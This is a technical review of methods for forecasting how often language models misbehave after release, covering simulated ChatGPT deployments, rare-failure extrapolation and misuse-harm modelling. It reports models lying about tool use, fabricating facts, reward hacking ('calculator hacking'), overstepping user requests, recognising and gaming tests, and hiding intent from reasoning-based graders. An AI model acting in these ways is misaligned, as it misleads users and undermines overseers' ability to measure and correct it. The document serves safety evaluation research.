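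| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Observed with GPT-5.4 | Simulation | "No change" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
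| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 |

Over all 20 behaviours, the published GPT-5.4 rates give a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change". The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are always a hundred times as common as others.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat "no change", and the data did not support it ($p=0.66$). Their score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count. For a rare behaviour with observed rate $q$, the penalty per reply for forecasting $p$ is approximately $p-q\ln p$. The simulation's extra penalty relative to a baseline forecast $b$ is therefore

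$$q\ln\frac{b}{p}+p-b .$$

For calculator hacking, described below, this is $0.000352\times\ln(11.0/1.7)+0.000017-0.000110\approx 0.0006$, nearly as large as the simulation's total deficit over all 20 behaviours. Fabricated facts added about 0.0010 to that deficit, and lying about tools reduced it by almost as much. The result therefore depends largely on these three behaviours, and a different set of 20 could easily have reversed it.

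The simulation's revised forecasts were at first ahead of "no change", though not significantly, scoring better on 12 of the 20 behaviours. The team then found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this put the simulation behind "no change". In the registered comparison with the converted Challenging Prompts scores, the simulation did better in 6 categories and worse in 3 ($p=0.047$). But the team also corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

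Predicting no change in a behaviour's rate tends to work well when successive models are similar. Simulation came closer to the real rate than this prediction for only 3 of the 9 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but for 8 of the 11 that changed more. Williams and colleagues stress the larger changes, which matter most for a release decision. However, selecting cases with large changes puts the no-change prediction at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every such case.

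Comparing a simulated rate with another simulated rate is more useful than comparing it with a real one. For GPT-5.4, eight simulated rates differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, but only four of those eight were closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than a prediction of no change from GPT-5.2. The difference between a simulated rate and a real one reflects both changes in the model and errors in the simulation. Comparing two simulated rates cancels the errors they share, and OpenAI has since adopted this practice.

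### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used ChatGPT's browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy whatever its training rewards without doing what its developers intended. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

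The team used calculator hacking to test the audit in step 3. They ran the audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the test.

An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after the model's release found no new kind of misbehaviour. The sample was large enough to make this informative. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is 0.5%. But this conclusion holds only if the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears 10 times or more, and one known example is weak evidence for that.

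The study's worst forecast of a rate was for calculator hacking. The simulation produced a rate of 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, when in fact it tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

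To find the cause, they ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations. If $r(5.4)$ is the real rate, $r(5.4\to5.2)$ the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4\to5.4)$ the rate when it continues its own, then

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)} .$$

The left side is the full error of the forecast. The first factor on the right compares the live product with a simulation on the same kind of conversations, so it measures how unfaithful the simulated environment is. The second factor measures the effect of changed usage. The two factors can cancel, for example if the environment contributes a factor of one half and the change in usage contributes a factor of two.

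The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method because fixing software is easier for a developer than predicting what users will do.

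The finding may not hold for every release. These models followed one another within months and offered similar features, so users had little reason to change how they used them. Even so, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with a single model than between one model and the next. Changes to the product's hidden instructions may explain some of this variation. The team now thinks they might have done better to sample only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period.

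A developer can run part of this check before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and checking whether the simulation reproduces the known rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports doing this for a later model, with a median error of 1.2. If the simulation cannot reproduce the old model's rate for a behaviour, the developer has little reason to trust its forecast of that behaviour for the new model.

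### Simulating tools and avoiding recognition

Environments are hardest to imitate when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files and networks outside the conversation, which evaluators can rarely recreate in full. They also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

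Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time of the task, and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services.

A judge model then saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick out the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, and the team tuned the simulator against this judge over several rounds, so a different judge might still detect flaws.

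More relevantly, simulated GPT-5.4 agents misbehaved at roughly the same rates as real ones. The team also forecast that the next model, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories, but they reported no outcomes to check this against. The evidence for agents is therefore that a simulation can reproduce a current model's rates of misbehavior, which is necessary for a good forecast but doesn't show that it can predict the next model's rates.

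Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as tests or real use, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour, and searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

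| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Simulated conversations were far closer to real use than any group of traditional tests was. The traditional tests were recognizable in large part by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

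The comparison differs from a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model tested before release continues conversations in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies. A model that can recognise another model's style could use that as a clue that it is being tested. Future models may also be better at noticing small differences between simulated and real use, and evidence from other tests suggests that some models already behave differently when they recognise a test.

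### Public data and outside checks

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so outsiders cannot run this method as it stands. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues used for their prevalence figures. Its conversations took place in 2023 and 2024, with much older models. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of them.

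With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, it was right 63.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for the dishonest behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

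A companion analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers five OpenAI models and finds a wider spread of forecast errors, with 95% of forecasts falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 did reproduce calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. A replayed conversation can therefore reveal a fault that the model that originally answered it never had.

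Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks as for other behaviours. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, six of which belong to this group, so they presumably calculated the two figures differently. Poor results in this group are unsurprising, though, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

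Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (rank correlation 0.97 across the 11 models in both rankings). The two tests agree, but nobody has compared either ranking with how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may reflect a model's general quality more than its conduct when the stakes are high.

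As of October 2026, no other laboratory or outside auditor appears to have published a replication. The evidence that simulation predicts misbehaviour comes from OpenAI staff, who studied OpenAI's models with OpenAI's graders. They published a failed hypothesis and their own data errors, which makes the results more credible but doesn't show whether the method would work for a company with different users or products.

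OpenAI has continued to use this method. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released in July 2026, it forecast that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that banned sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by a similar proportion. Those were the only statistically significant changes, under a lenient test that up to one in ten comparisons would pass by chance.

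OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the measured rates, because it had since changed the simulation too much for the two to be comparable. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. The problem will recur as long as the method keeps improving, unless OpenAI keeps a copy of the old graders and runs them again after each release.

### What a rate leaves out

#### Severity

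A misbehaviour rate counts every incident equally, regardless of severity. GPT-5.4 made needless requests for confirmation 17.6 times per 100,000 replies and produced banned sexual content involving minors 12.3 times. These rates are similar, even though a needless request wastes only a few seconds of someone's time, so adding up rates across categories would reveal little about harm. Incidents within a category also vary in severity, which the graders' yes-or-no judgements don't capture.

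OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, many of the observations behind this finding came from deployment simulation. Whether a low rate of unrequested actions is acceptable depends on what the actions are, since one deleted database may do more harm than thousands of unnecessary edits.

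#### Effects over several turns

The simulation covers only the next reply, but in real use a bad reply may lead a user to push further, and a flattering one may draw someone into longer and more dependent conversations. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. The omission might matter most for emotional reliance, where the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself. The simulation estimated 10.6 incidents of this behaviour per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 32.1. A simulated environment that doesn't match real use could explain the gap equally well, so the gap is only weak evidence that leaving out later turns matters.

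#### Traffic outside the sample

The ChatGPT study excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the models directly, Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It also excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and people who want to misuse a model have an obvious reason to refuse. A forecast could therefore be exactly right for the measured traffic but far off for the whole service. Validation after release doesn't reveal this error, because the same exclusions apply then.

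#### Grader error

Graders can mislead in the same way, since making the same mistakes before and after release leaves the forecast looking accurate. False alarms also hide real changes in the rate, and this effect grows as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 80% of cases but wrongly flags one in 10,000 replies without the behaviour. It will report about 18 incidents per 100,000 replies, of which 10 are false alarms. If the true rate then rises by 50%, the reported rate rises by only about 22%, from 18 to 22.

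Graders can disagree substantially. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) reanalysed a public collection of coding sessions, many of which an earlier model had labelled as failures. A newer judge model disagreed with 255 of 993 such labels (about 26%). This figure doesn't carry over to OpenAI's graders, which the company had validated for earlier system cards, because the collection concerns failed coding tasks.

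OpenAI's graders for dishonesty also depend on the model's private reasoning, which they read to see what it intended. If future models reveal less in that reasoning, the measured rate could fall while the behaviour stays the same. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the study, said after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that he was deeply worried by this trend.

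#### New abilities and rare events

Old conversations contain few requests that the old model could not fulfil. If a release lets ChatGPT send emails for the first time, last month's traffic will contain hardly any requests to send one, and sampling more of it won't help. Sample size does limit the measurement of very rare failures, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues therefore present their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and caution against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

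## Measuring the chance of failure per prompt to forecast rare events

Williams and colleagues still consider traditional stress tests crucial for failures too rare to measure with deployment simulation. Another approach is to measure how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, then extrapolate from the prompts with the highest chances.

### How much a clean test rules out

If a model fails independently at rate $R$ per conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ conversations is $(1-R)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

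$$(1-R)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad R\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If there are no failures in a million test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence, under what statisticians call the *rule of three*. That rate would mean 3,000 failures in every billion conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

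Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a test needs so that a model with a given failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure.

| True failure rate | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The eight public test suites in Kaur's review contain between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to reliably detect a 1% failure rate, but none is large enough for a 0.1% rate. On AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, a model with a 0.1% failure rate would show no failures 59% of the time.

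Comparing two models takes even more data. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the eight suites have between 15% and 59% power to tell them apart. Reaching the usual 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model. These figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many variants of one template. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

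### From a yes-or-no result to a probability

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, Anthropic) therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response sampled from a given prompt shows a particular behaviour. A prompt that fails on 1% of tries and one that fails on one in a billion will usually both pass a single-answer test, but the first is much more likely to cause an incident.

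Without this distinction, even a precise count can be hard to interpret. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often the model gave one.

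*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests to measure how much repeated sampling can reveal. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. A Llama model also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

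Grader errors could inflate the 74%. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and each request is sampled 10,000 times, a model that never misbehaves will appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests. Elicitation probabilities below the grader's error rate are therefore hard to trust unless someone checks the flagged answers.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

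$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

The score rises with $p$, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolation can't produce a forecast outside that range. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds (the $1/n$ quantile). If users send $n$ prompts, the highest score among them should be close to $Q(n)$.

The method then has four steps:

1. Measure $p$ for each of $m$ test prompts and convert it to a score.
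2. Rank the scores, and estimate that a fraction $i/(m+1)$ of all prompts would score above the $i$-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of that fraction on the other axis.
4. Extend the line to the fraction $1/n$.

The line has the form $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of prompts that score above $\psi$ and $a$ is negative. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution, and in one of them, the Gumbel family, $\log S$ is almost linear at the high end. Jones and colleagues expect this family by analogy with the regular way that a model's errors shrink during training, so the straight line is still an assumption to test for language models.

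By definition, the fraction above $Q(n)$ is $1/n$. Substituting this into the line gives

$$\log\frac1n=aQ(n)+b\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues print the last expression with $\log n-b$, which doesn't follow from the line before it. The correct term is $\log n+b$, as given in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026).

Suppose the line passes through a score of $-1.5$ at $n=100$ and $-1.2$ at $n=1{,}000$. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.3 to the score, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is $-0.6$. These scores convert to probabilities of about 1%, 4% and 16%. Here $a\approx-7.7$ and $b\approx-16.1$, and the misprinted formula would give a score of 3.6 for 100,000 prompts, or a probability of 97%.

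The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the highest scores. If the score at $n=1{,}000$ were $-1.3$ instead of $-1.2$, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 16% to about 9%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but those ten are still a small and random part of the test set.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the extrapolated quantiles to forecast three quantities:

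- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ prompts that users send.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once, or $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

These measures can rank the safety of two models differently. Suppose two models each receive 10,000 prompts. Model A has a 90% chance of failing on one prompt and never fails on the others, while Model B has a 0.1% chance of failing on every prompt.

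| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 90% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 50%) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 90% | 99.995% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.9 | 10 |

Model A is worse on the first two measures, but Model B has the higher aggregate risk. Jones and colleagues found Model B's pattern in real systems, where aggregate risk could be high even though no single prompt had a high elicitation probability.

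The right measure depends on how the harm would happen. Worst-query risk matters if people can find a bad prompt and reuse or share it. For example, if a prompt has a 1% elicitation probability, someone who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Aggregate risk suits harms where a single failure would be catastrophic. It corresponds to reliability, an older idea in software engineering. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing the next $n$ tasks without a failure, which is one minus the aggregate risk.

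For failures that are bad but tolerable in small numbers, aggregate risk is a poor measure because it approaches 100% for almost any model with enough users. The expected number of failures, $\sum_i p_i$, still differs between models. Dividing it by $n$ gives the average elicitation probability. If the prompts are a random sample of real use, this average estimates the deployment rate $R$ given by the context-weighted sum.

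### What to count as a harmful answer

Measuring an elicitation probability requires a definition of failure that a computer can check many times. Jones and colleagues used three stand-ins for a harmful answer.

| Stand-in | How they measured it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed harmful sentence | One pass through the model gives its exact probability | It misses every other way of giving the same information |
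| A keyword in that sentence | One pass, with the start of the sentence already in place | It assumes an attacker can write the start of the model's answer |
| The keyword anywhere in a sampled answer | At least 100 sampled answers per prompt | It is expensive, and a useless answer may contain the word |

Measuring the probability of the fixed sentence takes little compute, but it can greatly understate the danger. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a ten-word sentence has a probability of about 6 in a million if each word has a 30% chance. The model could still be almost certain to reveal the same information in other words, so a forecast can be accurate for the sentence but wrong about the harm.

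Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring the event that matters, but 100 samples provide little information about probabilities far below 1%. Jones and colleagues used repeated sampling only in a smaller experiment, and most of their published accuracy figures are for the fixed sentence or the keyword.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these as a test set to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and for the versions of those models from before they were trained as assistants. Their baseline, which they call log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

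The line was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 72% of forecasts. It underestimated the risk, the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The table converts the two methods' average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line | Typical error, baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 47 times | 235 times |
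| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | 19 times | 330 times |

The line is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error of 47 times is surprisingly large given that 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these misses probably mattered little in practice because the probabilities were tiny. The average difference between forecast and outcome was less than 2 percentage points.

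The smaller experiment with repeated sampling is more relevant to real use. It involved Claude 3.5 Haiku and at most 10,000 prompts per forecast. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test set would not rise. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% among the later prompts, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. That percentage covers only cases where the crossing happened, so it doesn't measure how often the method predicted a crossing that didn't happen.

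Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could guide a decision. A red-teamer with a fixed budget had to choose between many attack prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by the forecasts was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%.

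None of these forecasts covered a deployment more than a thousand times the size of the test set. For a service that receives a billion prompts a day, forecasting one day's use from a test of 1,000 prompts would require extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they lacked the resources to generate enough prompts to check.

### When the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt

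The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues met this assumption by drawing both sets from the same collection of generated prompts. But real attackers change their prompts in response to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

Even a random test set can miss the rare prompts most likely to cause failure. To extend the invented example, suppose one prompt in 5,000 is of a special kind with a 90% elicitation probability. A test set of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the line will describe only the other prompts and give a forecast of 16% for a deployment of 100,000. But that deployment will contain about 20 of the special prompts, so the true worst-query risk will be at least 90%.

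Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

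This differs sharply from the original study, where 34% of forecasts were underestimates. The generated prompts in that study were probably much more alike than messages from thousands of people, which would make the highest scores easier to extrapolate. The two studies also measure different failures, and an offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm. Still, the WildChat result is the better guide to varied real traffic, and it suggests developers should not treat the forecast as a cautious estimate.

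Schwarzer and Niekum also explain that the method might overestimate on more uniform prompts because the usual way of assigning fractions to the ten highest scores tends to make the fitted line too steep, which raises the forecast on average. Other ways of assigning them remove this bias, but they add no information about kinds of prompt missing from the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, forecast the second from the first, and train the model to reduce the error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In an early version without a safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from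 about 11% to over 50%. The final version blocks changes that would raise a prompt's risk score, and the risk fell as well. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks, so it is unclear whether a frontier developer could use the method.

### Measuring small probabilities directly

Several newer methods measure rare failures with less computation, which reduces the need to extrapolate. Angell and colleagues estimate a prompt's elicitation probability by *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

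This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply it to closed models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops a different way to estimate such probabilities and points out that they could be used in Jones and colleagues' extrapolation. That would replace the fixed sentence with something closer to actual harm.

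Better estimates for individual prompts also showed how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The rewrites often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. Testing only one wording of a request can therefore miss most of its risk.

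They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, with good results. This is easier than forecasting a deployment. The second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first, and because they split the rewrites at random, most of its requests also appeared in the first group in different words.

Evaluators can apply the same idea to prompts instead of answers, sampling more heavily where failures are common and then correcting for the oversampling. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million ordinary samples. They tested three models on arithmetic word problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures clustered on a few values. For one model, about 82% of the failures on one type of problem involved the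 fraction 2/7. Learning where failures clustered reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 156. With this method, they also found that two models with over 99.9% accuracy on the same type of problem had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.4.

The correction works because Kim and colleagues defined the set of problems themselves, so they know exactly how likely each one is. Nobody knows these probabilities for the prompts that people send to a chatbot. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead invent a distribution by turning random numbers into strings of words. They give these strings to a model, move step by step towards prompts that cause more extreme behaviour, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. For example, if three steps each keep the most extreme 10% of prompts, and 20% reach the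 target in a final step, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.2=0.0002$.

This needs only the model's replies, so Eshra and colleagues could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the chance of extremely long answers using as few as 200 evaluations, but the estimates varied substantially with the invented distribution. They present the results as reference values for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

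## Turning capability scores into estimates of harm

The methods so far estimate how often a model fails. The damage from misuse also depends on how many people try to misuse a model, how often they try, how often they succeed and what each success costs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to get from a benchmark score to an estimate of that damage. They wrote it at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The method has six steps:

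1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into numbers that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate those numbers for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI (the *baseline*).
4. Choose *key risk indicators*, which are measurable signs, such as benchmark scores, of how AI might change each number.
5. Ask experts what each number would be if an AI system reached a given score.
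6. Combine the answers into a range of estimates for yearly damage.

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

### Breaking harm into factors

The SaferAI categories allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack. The team kept those that were realistic and mostly had precedents, which favours familiar crimes over new ones. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

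For each scenario, expected yearly harm is

$$H=N\times a\times p\times d,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ is the damage from a success. As an invented example, 100 attackers who each make 10 attempts, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, cause $50 million of expected harm a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 8% and the attempts to 15, expected harm rises to $120 million.

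That increase is a factor of 2.4, the product of 1.6 from better attacks and 1.5 from more frequent attacks. A benchmark of hacking skill gives some evidence about the first factor but none about the second, which depends on how criminals use the time they save. An evaluator who used the benchmark and left everything else at the baseline would estimate $80 million.

An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so its chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each stage. Dividing the attack into more stages makes each one easier to match with a benchmark. But it also forces the modeller to specify how the attack proceeds, which leaves out routes that an expert might have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

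Baseline numbers come from crime statistics, case reports and expert review. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it gave one reviewer, along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one reviewer and planted errors.

### Choosing an indicator for each factor

The fourth step determines what the AI evaluation contributes to the estimate. Murray and colleagues consider four kinds of indicator. Uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI, and red-teaming are the most comprehensive, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested. Incident reports are too scarce. That leaves benchmarks, which are cheap and work for many models.

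A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble part of the scenario, is trusted by other researchers and is still too hard for the best models to complete. For simplicity, the team also required the tasks to be realistic and rankable by difficulty, and the scoring not to rely on another AI model. They examined about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

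Each factor gets the benchmark with the most relevant tasks. The table shows the choices for ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. It leaves out the technical stages. The estimates are the most likely values according to an AI model playing the part of experts, a method explained in the next part of this section.

| Factor | Benchmark and reason | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
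| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | BountyBench: resembles the early stages, which should affect how many groups try | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | BountyBench: same reason | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Cost of recovery | Cybench: has cryptography tasks, and encryption affects recovery | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Chance that the victim pays | Cybench: weak link through the quality of encryption | 30% | 34% | 30% |
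| Ransom, if paid | Cybench: same weak link | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |

The benchmarks match the technical stages best, because most of their tasks require skills similar to an attacker's, though one of these stages fits neither benchmark well. The link to the number of groups and attempts is indirect. AI that can do the tasks makes the early stages easier, and easier attacks should attract more attempts. This is plausible, but no benchmark score can support it, because it is a claim about how criminals behave. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

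The benchmarks are the poorest match for phishing by amateurs, which is the subject of one of the main results. Of the nine scenarios, it had the largest estimated increase in harm from the AI of October 2025. The stated reasons were that AI can write personalized emails and gather information about victims, but neither benchmark tests these abilities. The estimate may be right, but it relied little on the benchmark score.

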